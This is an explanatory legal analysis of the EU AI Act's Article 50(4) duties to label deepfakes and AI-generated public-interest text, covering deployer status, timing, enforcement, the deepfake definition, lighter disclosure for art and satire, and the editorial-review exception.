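# The EU AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated public-interest text (Article 50(4))

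## What Article 50(4) requires, whom it binds and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, "the Act") is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, imposes two disclosure duties. Organisations and professionals who use AI to produce a deepfake, roughly an image, recording or video that passes for real, must disclose that AI generated or altered it. Those who use AI to produce text and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest must do the same, unless the text went through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The duties aim to reduce impersonation, deception and fraud, and to let people judge what they see and read knowing where it came from.

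### The provision and its origin

*Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, on ai-act-law.eu, contains the full text of Article 50. Paragraph 4 has two subparagraphs, one on deepfakes and one on AI-generated public-interest text.

The first duty concerns deepfakes ("deep fakes" in the Act's spelling). Article 3(60) defines them as images, audio or video that AI has generated or manipulated, that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and that a person would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The duty falls on the deployer, meaning the person or organisation that uses the AI system. Where the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work, the deployer must still disclose that the work contains such content, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

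The second subparagraph concerns public-interest text. The deployer need not label such text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for its publication. Deepfakes have no such exception, so a newspaper that makes a deepfake image must label it even if a picture editor has carefully reviewed it.

Both duties have a law enforcement exception for uses of AI that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* ("the Guidelines"), its interpretation of Article 50 dated 20 July 2026, give the example of an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat on social media. The Commission reads the exception strictly and asks for an explicit law that authorises use without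 disclosure, whereas Article 50(4) itself requires only that the law authorise the use. On the Commission's reading, a police force could not leave off the label merely because it has a general power to investigate.

Under Article 50(5), the disclosure must reach people in a "clear and distinguishable manner", at the latest when they first encounter the content, and must meet any accessibility rules that already apply to the publication. The European Commission takes "first" to mean each person's first encounter. If viewers are likely to join a video halfway through, a notice in the opening seconds does not adequately inform them, and the deployer should repeat it later where possible. A notice in the terms of use or under several layers of menus does not satisfy Article 50(5).

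The Commission included the deepfake duty in Article 52(3) of its 2021 proposal for the Act. The European Audiovisual Observatory's note on the proposal, *European Commission*, describes a rule for image, audio and video content only. Angelica Fernandez, a legal scholar at the University of Luxembourg, found it surprising that the proposal dealt with deepfakes at all, and counted enforcement of the duty among the concerns. The text duty came later, during negotiations between Parliament and Council, and was part of the final law. That law appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the Act's implementation, *AI Act* (2025).

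### The visible label and the hidden marking

The duty in Article 50(4) is easy to confuse with the one in Article 50(2), which falls on providers. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Providers of generative systems must mark the output in a machine-readable form, for instance with metadata or a watermark, so that software can detect it as artificial.

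A deployer cannot rely on the machine-readable marking required by Article 50(2) to comply with Article 50(4). The European Commission explains that the label required by Article 50(4) must be something people can see or hear without special tools or any action on their part. A person scrolling past a picture would not see a signal in its metadata. The Act's wording supports this reading, since Article 50(4) requires the deployer to "disclose" rather than to use a machine-readable format, and Article 50(5) adds that the disclosure must reach natural persons.

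The Act requires machine-readable marking on most synthetic output, but requires the label only on deepfakes and public-interest text. An AI-generated fantasy novel therefore needs the marking but not the label. A company that builds its own generator and publishes deepfakes with it is both a provider and a deployer, so it has both duties.

### Who counts as a deployer

Under Article 3(4), a deployer is any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity. Most of the hard cases depend on the meaning of "authority", which the European Commission understands as responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, including what happens to the output. A deployer does not need technical control over the system.

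A media company whose editors use AI to help cover current events is a deployer, but its journalists, designers and animators are not if they act on its instructions and under its control. The duty also stays with the company when it uses freelancers who work on its behalf and under its responsibility. A freelancer who decides alone to use AI and sells the finished piece therefore seems to be the deployer of that piece.

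Article 50(4) binds individuals only when they use AI professionally. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of answers to common questions, treats regular economic benefit as a sign of professional activity. An influencer who earns steadily from a channel has to label deepfakes on it, but a private person who shares a deepfake they made on social media does not. This is a generous reading of Article 2(10), which exempts only "purely personal, non-professional activity". The Commission itself says the activity must be both personal and non-professional. One could argue that a fabricated video of a candidate, posted publicly in the week of an election, is no longer purely personal even if its maker earns nothing from it. The Guidelines nevertheless list deepfakes on social media among the exempt uses, with no limit on audience or subject,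 though a court might well disagree.

An advertising agency that decides to generate a celebrity's likeness is a deployer, but a client that only commissions the advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not. The European Commission gives no example of a client that orders an AI-generated presenter and approves each version. Such a client has taken part in the decisions that make up authority over the use of AI, so it would be unwise to assume that only the agency has the duty to disclose.

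Companies outside the EU come under the duty where people use the output in the Union. The Commission applies this only where the deployer itself foresees that the content will circulate in the Union, because it directs the content there or authorises its distribution there. This is narrower than the literal text, which would also cover a foreign publisher whose content reached Europe by accident. However, the Commission counts posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as enough. The duty does not cover content that reaches the Union through channels the deployer could neither foresee nor control.

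Hosting services, online platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are not deployers, and labelling someone else's deepfake does not make them deployers. A platform that generates images for its own marketing is a deployer. The European Commission encourages services that pass on content to preserve existing labels and help audiences recognise AI content, but the Act does not require it. Because private use is also exempt, if a private person makes a deepfake and a broadcaster shows it, neither has to label it under Article 50(4). The audience then depends on media law or professional codes for any warning.

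The Act excludes AI systems whose sole purpose is scientific research, along with their output, but the exclusion ends once someone uses the output for another purpose. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50.

### The Act, the Guidelines and the Code

Publishers will find the answer spread across three documents with very different legal force. The Act is binding law in every member state. The Guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter in practice because the Commission wrote them partly to assist the authorities that enforce Article 50, and Article 99(1) requires member states to take such guidelines into account in their rules on penalties.

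The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content ("the Code"), of 10 June 2026, is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have assessed it as adequate. Organisations that sign the Code ("signatories") can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the authorities will then concentrate on whether they have kept its commitments.

It is not entirely clear how much protection that gives. The European Commission describes adherence as a "legally certain" way of demonstrating compliance. But according to recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the AI Omnibus, codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. An authority or a court could therefore still find that a signatory had followed the Code and infringed the Act, though an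 authority would have to justify that finding given that the Commission had called the Code adequate.

Deployers that do not join the Code may comply by other means. The Commission expects them to explain how their measures meet the law, for instance through a gap analysis that compares those measures with the Code's, although Article 50 does not require this. They are likely to receive more requests for information than deployers that join.

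### From when

Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026, regardless of the AI system's age. A deepfake made before that date needs no label, according to the European Commission. For text, the duty depends on the date of publication, so an article that AI drafted in July and a website posted in September needs a label unless the editorial exception applies.

The wording explains the rule for text, since the duty attaches to text "which is published". The rule for deepfakes is less secure because Article 50(5) ties disclosure to the moment of exposure, and a deepfake made in July but first shown in September reaches all of its viewers after the duty began. The Commission encourages holders of old deepfakes to label them, but does not expect them to audit archives or reprint packaging. The Commission's question-and-answer page is looser than the Guidelines on this point. It states that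 content generated before 2 August 2026 needs no retroactive label, and omits the qualification for text published later.

Under the new Article 111(4), added by the AI Omnibus, providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to introduce machine-readable marking. Deployers had no such grace period. For four months, a publisher could therefore be required to label a deepfake visibly while the provider of the tool that made it could lawfully omit the machine-readable marking. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the date from which Article 50(4) applies.

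### Authorities, complaints and fines

Enforcement began on the day the duty took effect, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). National market surveillance authorities supervise nearly all deployers and enforce the Act against them.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, has a much narrower role. Under Article 75(1), as amended, it has exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive sectors. The AI Office's competence covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same group. So a newspaper that makes a deepfake with a commercial image generator answers to its national authority,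 even if the generator's developer answers to the AI Office. A developer that makes a promotional deepfake with its own model and system would normally answer to the AI Office for the label as well. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for the EU's own institutions.

Anyone with grounds to believe that a deployer has infringed Article 50 may complain under Article 85. The complainant need not be the person shown in the deepfake. Authorities can also act on their own initiative. A national authority that suspects an infringement within the AI Office's competence can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office then has four months to say whether it will act.

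The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of EUR 2 billion, the maximum is therefore EUR 60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower figure applies, so a small publisher with a turnover of EUR 5 million faces a fine of at most EUR 150,000.

The AI Omnibus extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the small and medium-sized category. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of EUR 100 million, this cut the maximum fine from EUR 15 million to EUR 3 million. EU institutions can be fined at most EUR 750,000. When setting the actual fine, authorities consider factors such as the gravity and duration of the infringement, whether it was deliberate and how far the deployer cooperated. They may also count commitments kept under the Code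 in the deployer's favour.

### Duties under other laws

Article 50(6) leaves other transparency duties in place, and other laws may apply to the same content. A deepfake of an identifiable living person generally involves personal data, so the deployer needs a legal basis under data protection law and must inform that person. Copyright, trade mark law and national rights over a person's image or voice may also apply. Very large platforms have separate obligations under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. One way they may reduce systemic risks is by prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video, whatever technology produced them. A deployer can meet its own disclosure duty on a platform by using the platform's labelling tool, if the resulting label is clear and distinguishable. The European Commission says the deployer remains responsible for the label.

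Disclosure also does not make unlawful content lawful, as Recital 137 of the Act states. For example, since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI-generated sexual and intimate content made without consent, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban prohibits deployers from using any AI system to produce such material. If the material shows an identifiable adult, that person must have explicitly consented to its creation. A company that generated a realistic nude image of an actor without consent would infringe Article 5 however prominently it labelled the picture. The maximum fine is also higher, at EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and small mid-caps do not get the benefit of the lower figure for this infringement (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

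## Deciding whether an image, recording or video is a deepfake, and how art and satire are treated

Under Article 50(4), a deployer must label an image, recording or video only if it is a deepfake, a term whose legal meaning is much wider than its everyday one. The European Commission divides the definition in Article 3(60) into four criteria, all of which must be met: the content resembles its subject, the subject is "existing", the subject is of a kind listed in the definition, and the content falsely appears authentic or truthful.

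### Resemblance and subject matter

Under Recital 134 of the Act, the resemblance must also be appreciable. The European Commission takes this to mean that the output must be highly similar to its subject, but not identical. It expects the deployer to compare the two objectively, looking at how far the output reproduces the subject's distinctive features. A cloned voice can therefore meet the test even if a sound engineer could tell it from the original.

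The list of subjects excludes very little. "Persons" covers a person's face, voice, behaviour and performance. "Objects" range from buildings to consumer goods, and "events" include everyday scenes such as a tradesman at work. The Commission reads "entities" as animals and other non-human living things, which is odd. The German version of the definition, as quoted by the photographers' association FREELENS, has "Einrichtungen", meaning institutions, and the parallel rule in the Digital Services Act refers to "places or other entities", as if the word were a catch-all. The Commission's reading makes little practical difference, since a realistic fake of a wolf in a school playground would count as an event anyway.

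### Whether "existing" includes people who never existed

Under the Guidelines, the subject can be invented as long as it "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", so a realistic portrait of a fictional nurse meets the criterion. Dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying unaided do not, because they are unrealistic and have no potential to mislead. This reading matters commercially because companies now use AI for stock photographs, synthetic presenters and generic street scenes that depict no particular person or place.

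The argument for treating depictions of invented people and events as deepfakes rests mainly on the purpose of Article 50(4), which is meant to reduce deception and manipulation. An invented eyewitness to an invented massacre can deceive people as well as a copy of a real one. Łabuz (2025), in *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*, proposed interpreting the definition by its purpose because a narrow linguistic reading could leave some synthetic media outside the duty. Zolynski (2026), in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*, also finds support in the wording, because the definition includes "events". A fabricated riot need not copy a real one, so the definition seems to cover more than imitations of real things.

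EASA (2025), which represents Europe's advertising self-regulators, argued the other side most fully. It said that "resembles", "existing" and the recital's "appreciably" together point to a particular subject that the viewer can identify, so realistic but generic content falls outside the definition. It also noted that people usually use "deepfake" to mean a false depiction of an identifiable person. The German text offers some support for this reading, since it refers to "wirklichen" (real) persons, and an invented nurse is not a real person.

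The criticism grew after the Commission published its draft in May 2026. In ACT's *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026), eight associations of broadcasters and advertising sellers objected that the Commission had equated "existing" with "realistic" and so departed from Article 3(60). In BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations under Article 50 AI Act* (2026), four technology associations asked the Commission to limit the definition to things that "actually exist". EuroCommerce, the retailers' association, cited a glossary from the Act's preparatory documents that describes deepfakes as making someone do or say something they did not (*Concerns disproportionate broad scope AI Act Guidelines on transparency*, 2026).

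The glossary is weak evidence, because the legislature later adopted a definition that also covers objects, places and events. A better objection is that the Commission's reading makes the word "existing" almost redundant. Content that passes for authentic will nearly always show something plausible, so the fourth criterion would exclude the dragons even without the second.

On the other hand, the narrow reading would exempt less content than its supporters suggest. A fabricated explosion beside the Eiffel Tower would still be a deepfake, because the tower exists. The reading would mostly exempt invented people in generic settings, such as a fake patient praising a medicine or a fake soldier confessing to a war crime. The Court of Justice usually reads EU legislation in the light of its purpose as well as its wording, and it would probably hesitate to let such content go unlabelled. The Commission's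 reading therefore has a fair chance of surviving, although this point would be a good starting place for a deployer that wanted to challenge the Guidelines.

The Commission kept its broad reading of "existing" in the final guidelines. Its *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* had included anything that "can exist or could have existed in reality". The final text inserts "plausibly" and explains that such content can be a major source of deception. The law firm Reed Smith concluded that the technology industry did not get the narrower concept it had hoped for. Startmag's *AI, here is how the EU watered down the rules on labels* reported almost the opposite, that pressure from the advertising industry had prevailed. Both accounts are partly right, because the Commission also gave advertising and film more leeway under the fourth criterion.

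### Who has to be misled, and about what

The European Commission considers content authentic if its source or making is what it purports to be, and truthful if what it represents is correct. The definition joins the two with "or", so accurate content can still be a deepfake. The Commission's examples of deepfakes include a video in which a company's AI avatar of its chief executive congratulates the staff on last year's results. The figures may be right and the sentiment sincere, but the chief executive never gave the speech.

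Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. EuroCommerce objected to this, but the definition depends only on how the content would appear, and Zolynski also finds that it does not require an intent to mislead. Consent makes no difference either. BSA and its co-signatories wanted to exclude content that the person depicted had authorised, but the Commission did not take up the suggestion. Reed Smith points out that a realistic synthetic voiceover may need a label even if the speaker fully agreed to it. The speaker's consent does not prevent listeners from mistaking it for a real recording.

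Photorealistic content is more likely to be a deepfake, but the deployer also has to consider the message, the setting and what the audience expects. Even an untrue image may fall outside the definition if the foreseeable audience does not expect authenticity or truth.

It is harder to decide whose expectations count. For chatbots, Article 50(1) refers to a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, but Article 3(60) refers only to "a person". The European Commission concludes that the deployer must consider the whole audience it can reasonably foresee, not just an average viewer. That audience includes children, older people and people who know little about AI. Content may be a deepfake even if it would mislead only these groups.

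Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* noted that this departs from the established standard in EU consumer law, and ACT complained that the draft judged content by "the most easily misled viewer". The difference in wording between the two provisions gives the Commission reasonable support. The Commission also moderated the test in the final version, so that deployers need not consider people who see the content because third parties spread it beyond the foreseeable audience. A company can judge a video in its staff newsletter with only its staff in mind, but if it posts the same video on a public platform, it should expect children and pensioners to see it.

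In the Guidelines, the Commission tells deployers to consider both the audience's expectations and the audience members who are most easily misled, but it does not explain which prevails when the two conflict. For example, adults at a fantasy film do not expect authenticity, but a seven-year-old beside them might believe what is on the screen.

### Edits too small to matter

Much routine photo and sound editing now uses AI, and most of it does not create a deepfake. The European Commission exempts changes that hardly affect a person's view of whether the content is authentic or truthful. Its examples include lighting and colour correction, noise reduction, cosmetic adjustments and the removal of a passer-by. The draft referred only to "minor, technical aspects", but the final text also covers insignificant changes of substance, as the broadcasters had requested.

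How much an edit matters depends on the picture. *May contain trace amounts of AI* (Padlewska-Oleksy, Górska and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. Strengthening the colours in a landscape is harmless, but recolouring a photograph of a political meeting to make it look hostile probably creates a deepfake. Erasing the crowd from a beach to make a busy resort look deserted may also create one. Extending a meadow with more meadow is safe, but adding Wawel Castle to the horizon may not be. The Commission is particularly wary of edits to pictures used in journalism, where substantial changes to the background that go beyond standard editorial practice may affect how people judge a picture's authenticity.

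Phone cameras make it harder to tell a minor edit from a deepfake. Meding and Sorge (2024) compared photographs of the moon taken on the same model of phone with and without its AI "Scene Optimizer", and discussed software that gives everyone in a group photograph a smile and open eyes. Neither case appears in the Guidelines. Correcting eyelids in a company's team portrait would probably pass as a cosmetic adjustment. Adding smiles to a news photograph of ministers leaving failed negotiations would misrepresent how they behaved and would be hard to defend as a minor edit.

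### Advertising, company videos and films

Whether an advertising image is a deepfake depends mainly on whether it misleads people about the product. The European Commission accepts that an image of a real car against an AI-generated landscape is not a deepfake, so long as the advertisement does not mislead about the car's appearance, characteristics or use. An AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is, and so can mislead the audience, is a deepfake. A restaurant chain that used AI to generate a picture of a burger taller and juicier than the one it sells would need to label it. The chain would not need a label if a food stylist had achieved the same effect by hand, because no AI would be involved. Either picture might still infringe the law on misleading advertising.

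The car and the flattering product image were both added after the draft. They largely address EuroCommerce's complaint that the draft could cover an AI-generated living room around a sofa. A retailer that shows the real sofa accurately should now be able to leave the room unlabelled, even though the room looks real and does not exist.

Advertisements with people in them are less clear. Padlewska-Oleksy and colleagues think that an advertisement showing a real model in an AI-generated Paris café would probably be a deepfake, because viewers would believe that the scene took place. That view may be too cautious for a coat advertisement, because the Commission allows advertisers to replace backgrounds for clearly aesthetic purposes. It seems right for a travel agency's advertisement, because the café is part of what the agency sells.

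Employees could easily mistake the chief executive's avatar for a real recording. In another of the Commission's examples, an advertisement shows AI-generated mice arguing about cheese. Nobody is likely to think that the mice held the conversation, so the advertiser does not need to label it, even if the mice look lifelike. The same reasoning applies to sound. Cloning the voices of a podcast's regular presenters creates a deepfake, but using a replicated voice for a fictional character in an audiobook does not, provided listeners are not deceived about who is narrating.

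In film, the Commission treats AI-generated backgrounds differently from AI-generated or AI-altered performers. Real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie or ancient city do not make a deepfake, because audiences expect background effects. A de-aged actor, a digital replica of a dead actor or a wholly synthetic performer does count as one, because these are essential elements that affect how the audience perceives the film. The Commission's definition of authenticity includes the involvement of real human beings. This appears to answer the objection that cinema audiences do not expect truth from actors either, since viewers who know that the story is invented still assume that someone performed it.

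Documentaries face a stricter test because their audiences expect facts. An AI-generated ancient city that needs no label in a feature film might need one in a history programme that presents it as genuine footage. However, a science programme can show a presenter walking in front of an AI-altered animation of retreating glaciers without labelling the animation.

### Lighter disclosure for art and satire

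The film with the de-aged actor can use the lighter disclosure that Article 50(4) allows for a deepfake in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work or programme". It needs only an unobtrusive notice that the film contains a deepfake, not a conspicuous label across the picture.

The European Commission defines each of the five kinds of work. Artistic works are made for the purpose of art, such as music, cinema and visual art. Creative works involve creative choices, which rules out works made mainly for functional or technical reasons. Satirical works use humour to criticise society, politics, business or public figures. Fictional works are cultural works with an imaginary but lifelike setting. Analogous works, such as game imagery that simulates real people, share traits with the others but do not fit neatly into one category.

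The word "evidently" considerably narrows this list. The audience must be able to recognise what kind of work the deepfake belongs to, and the Commission looks at its style, where it appears and what audiences expect there. Zolynski sees the word as a guard against false claims of artistic purpose, but warns that "analogous" could widen the category again. The Commission interprets all five categories strictly and excludes content whose nature may be unclear to the audience. Padlewska-Oleksy and colleagues suggest that lighter disclosure is enough when it is unclear whether the lighter rule applies. That advice is risky because the Guidelines require the standard label if the audience is unsure what kind of work it is seeing or hearing.

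The test for satire can be strict. The Commission accepts an altered image of a politician in a scene clearly meant to criticise policy "in a humorous manner", a phrase it added after the draft. A serious attack video with an invented speech would not qualify. Realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes on social media and pictures of celebrities doing things they never did would not qualify either if they lack any fictional, satirical or analogous purpose.

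If a deepfake is both informative and creative, the Commission wants its informative character always to prevail, so that the standard label applies. This rule has no clear basis in Article 50(4), which allows lighter disclosure whenever the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic or similar work. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's remark that some documentaries may count as evidently creative. Taken literally, the rule would deny lighter disclosure to much political satire, which often informs people while mocking someone. A broadcaster could reasonably argue that an obviously satirical programme is still satirical when it contains facts.

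News organisations cannot use the lighter disclosure allowed for art and satire in their reporting. They must also label a deepfake even if an editor has reviewed it, since the editorial exception covers only text. A web page could therefore show an AI-generated picture that needs a label next to an AI-drafted article that doesn't, because an editor reviewed the article and the publisher took responsibility for it.

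EASA had argued that advertising is by nature "evidently creative". The draft excluded content with a "primarily" informative or commercial purpose, and BSA wanted that test removed. The final text excludes only content that is "exclusively" informative or commercial and recognisable as such, which is slightly less restrictive for advertisers. Reed Smith still considers advertising unlikely ever to qualify, a slightly stricter view than that of the Guidelines, which allow for it in specific situations. A teleshopping video with simulated customers does not qualify, and neither does a synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a sponsored product. A short comic film with a digitally revived actor, in which the brand appears only at the end, would be more likely to qualify.

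The lighter disclosure duty for art and satire changes only how the deployer informs the audience. Recital 134 makes it subject to safeguards for the rights and freedoms of third parties, so data protection law and copyright apply to a deepfake in a film as they do to any other.

### Tickets, packaging and end credits

Commitment 3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* covers these works. Signatories use the EU icon or an equivalent label, but may place it to suit the work. On a website or in an app, the disclosure can sit next to the picture or player instead of on it, or be a short note, as long as people can perceive it without clicking or searching. For exhibitions, cinemas and festivals, it can appear at the entrance or point of sale, for instance on a ticket or in a leaflet. For a film or recording on disc, it can go on the packaging.

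All these methods can reach people before they see or hear the deepfake. End credits normally cannot, and Article 50(5) requires disclosure no later than first exposure. That deadline applies to all information due under Article 50(4), including lighter disclosure, as the European Commission confirms in the Guidelines. Yet the final Code lists "beginning/ end credits" among its examples of disclosure that meets the deadline, and does not explain how a notice after the film can be in time. Bird & Bird's *A clear lens on AI* had raised the question of end credits when the Code was still a draft, using the example of an actor whom AI had made to look older.

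Some lawyers still accept end credits. Reed Smith thinks they may be appropriate in some circumstances. Padlewska-Oleksy and colleagues list them as an option for cinema, but say audiences must have a realistic chance to notice the information before or during their encounter with the work. The best argument for end credits is that an early notice might spoil a surprise, and the Guidelines tell deployers to consider the special features of creative works when applying the deadline.

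But Article 50(4) relaxes how deployers must disclose such content and does not mention when. An early notice need not spoil much either, because the deployer has to disclose only that the film contains such content, not which scene or actor it concerns. The European Commission's Code also requires a label that viewers can easily notice under normal viewing conditions, and many people leave the cinema or start the next episode before the credits finish.

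End credits alone are therefore a weak way to comply. A signatory of the Code could at least cite its wording if an authority objected, but the Code cannot override the Act. A film company would be safer with a brief notice on the ticket, in the opening titles or on the streaming page viewers see before pressing play. It could then use the end credits to explain what AI changed.

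## Deciding whether a text must be labelled, and what counts as editorial control

The duty to label text is narrower than the duty to label deepfakes. AI-generated or AI-altered text needs a label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, the editorial exception may remove the need for a label.

### Published, and meant to inform

The European Commission considers a text published if an indeterminate, fairly large number of unrelated people could read it, at once or one after another, even if it is behind a paywall. The Commission adapted this test from Court of Justice rulings, including copyright cases about what counts as "the public". Professional correspondence, messages in a small closed chat group and articles on a company's internal network do not count as published. A company that congratulates its staff through an AI avatar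 of its chief executive must label the video, but it can post the same speech on its intranet as AI-written text without a label.

The text must also be intended to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, so opinion columns count as well as news reports. The European Commission's draft of May 2026 excluded text with an "entirely distinct objective", such as entertainment, and gave novels and poems "in any genre" as examples of exempt text. The final version drops the entertainment exclusion and mentions only fantasy novels. An AI-written satirical column about a finance minister is therefore probably covered now, because it gives readers an opinion as well as entertaining them. The lighter disclosure for satire applies only to deepfakes, so the column needs either an ordinary label or an editor's review.

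Article 50(4) does not state how much of a text AI must have written. The Commission's examples include a summary of an article by a human author, and an article that AI altered only in parts. *AI-generated journalism* (Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues, 2024) suggested that the duty should apply once AI writes part of an article's substance, but not if a journalist uses AI only for research. That fits the wording of the Act, which covers text that an AI system "generates or manipulates". A reporter who uses a chatbot to find documents but writes the article without AI does not have to label it.

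### How far "public interest" reaches

Matters of public interest are those that are relevant to society at large, locally or internationally, and merit public debate or scrutiny. The European Commission lists politics, public services, justice, fundamental rights, public security, health, the environment and consumer safety. It also includes any economic, financial, political, scientific or cultural development that may be a relevant subject of public debate. The draft set a higher threshold by requiring developments to have "potentially important public implications".

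The Commission's examples show that the duty extends well beyond journalism:

| Covered, unless the editorial exception applies | Not covered |
|---|---|
| A summary on a newspaper's website of an article about a town council decision | A fantasy novel |
| A lifestyle website's comparison of diets for a disease in middle-aged women | A chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see |
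| A listed company's reports with information for investors | A consultant's advice to a client on complying with the law |
| A meteorological institute's storm warning on social media | Advertising and product descriptions without claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability |

Under the entry on advertising, a single sentence can determine whether the disclosure duty applies. An AI-written shampoo description that mentions only the lemon scent needs no label, but adding a claim that the shampoo is safe for babies could make the duty apply.

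The diet example was originally about an academic paper. The Commission replaced the paper with a lifestyle website and added academic peer review to its examples of human review. The labelling duty can still cover academic papers, but a properly reviewed one should qualify for the exception.

Piasecki and colleagues doubted that publishers could apply a public-interest test, because any article may attract wide interest. They proposed labelling all AI-generated news instead. In their experiment, 227 people in the Netherlands saw a headline about either a donation to the national museum or rising immigration, with a note that a journalist or an AI had written the article. They reported that people wanted to know the source whether or not the subject was controversial. For news publishers, the Commission's broad definition of public interest comes close to their proposal to label everything.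 The duty may not cover a plain list of football results, but it would cover a story about public money for the stadium.

The draft also said in a footnote that text meeting all three conditions could never qualify for the personal-use exemption, but the final section on text omits the footnote. A private person who posts an AI-written essay on tax policy to a blog that earns them nothing therefore has a better argument for leaving the essay unlabelled than the draft allowed.

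### Human review and editorial control

A deployer can leave covered text unlabelled only if two conditions are met: someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Some official summaries blur the second condition. The European Commission's question-and-answer page states that reviewed text needs no label, but does not mention responsibility in the same sentence. The Code has a more serious flaw, because the Commission defines "published text" there as text without review or control "and where no natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility". Taken literally, this would free a newspaper from labelling articles nobody had read, because the newspaper is responsible for everything it publishes. The Act clearly requires a label in that case, and a signatory should follow the Act.

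Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text. The final version of the Guidelines added that this review must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editorial entity, such as an editor-in-chief, has the authority to approve, change or reject the substance, and uses that authority in practice.

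The European Commission rejects several substitutes for review or control:

- spell-checking, grammatical correction and other purely formal checks
- an editorial policy that exists but that nobody has applied to the text
- automated review, including review by a second AI system
- quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the substance

The Act's wording supports most of this list. It requires that the content "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control", so a written policy alone is not enough. The fact-checking minimum has less support, because the Act does not specify what a review must include. A court would probably still accept that minimum, because a reviewer who let invented quotations through unchecked would do little to prevent the deception that Article 50 is meant to reduce.

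The Commission does not require someone other than the person who used the AI to review the text. A health reporter who generates a draft and checks every claim has carried out a human review. The same seems true of a climate scientist who self-publishes an AI-drafted book after checking it. The Commission does give a self-published climate book as an example of a text that needs a label, but in that example no competent person has reviewed the book.

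Organisations outside the media can also use the exception. For example, a public official can approve an AI-generated safety warning, and a listed company's compliance staff can review its sustainability report. An AI-supported translation qualifies if a person has reviewed it. This implies that an unreviewed translation of a covered article needs a label even if a journalist wrote the original.

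### Editorial responsibility and the European Media Freedom Act

Under the Guidelines, editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including for the review or control. An individual, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold it. The Commission wants the identity and contact details of the responsible person or function to be easy to find, for instance in a website's terms and conditions or a newspaper's colophon.

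The Act itself contains no such requirement. *Who has to say it was AI?*, the Media and Journalism Research Center's introduction to a study of how European newsrooms apply the duty, notes that outlets seem to have no legal duty to publish the name of their responsible editor. An authority would therefore struggle to deny the exception just because a publisher left out an email address. Publishing the details is still sensible because it helps show that someone accepted responsibility before a complaint arrived.

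The European Media Freedom Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on media services, defines editorial responsibility differently from the Guidelines. Article 2(8) defines it as effective control over the selection and organisation of programmes or press publications, "regardless of the existence of liability under national law". Editorial responsibility therefore depends on who decides what appears, whereas under the Guidelines, it depends on who is legally answerable for what appears. The European Commission wants the AI Act's concept interpreted in line with media law, but also treats it as distinct so that companies and public bodies outside the media can use the exception.

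For most newspapers, the same company meets both definitions. Different companies could meet them if a newspaper hired an agency to choose and edit the articles in a supplement but remained legally responsible for publishing it. The agency would have effective control, and the newspaper would hold editorial responsibility under the Guidelines. The newspaper could still rely on the exception if the agency's editors had properly reviewed the text, because the Act does not require the reviewer and the responsible person to be the same.

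### One summary in three versions

Suppose a reporter writes an article about a town council's decision to close a swimming pool, and the newspaper's software generates a summary and posts it on the website automatically. An editor approved the article, but nobody reviewed the summary, so the summary needs a label. The newspaper's legal responsibility for the page meets only one of the two conditions for exemption.

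An editor then compares the summary with the article and the council's decision, corrects the closing date and approves the new version. The newspaper can now remove the label. The approval does not excuse any earlier failure to label the summary, because readers saw the first version before anyone checked it.

That evening, another AI tool rewrites the approved summary for the newspaper's app and changes "will close" to "may close". The editorial exception no longer applies, because a rule that the Commission added after the draft voids it after any substantive AI intervention that follows sign-off. The newspaper must restore the label or have an editor check the new wording.

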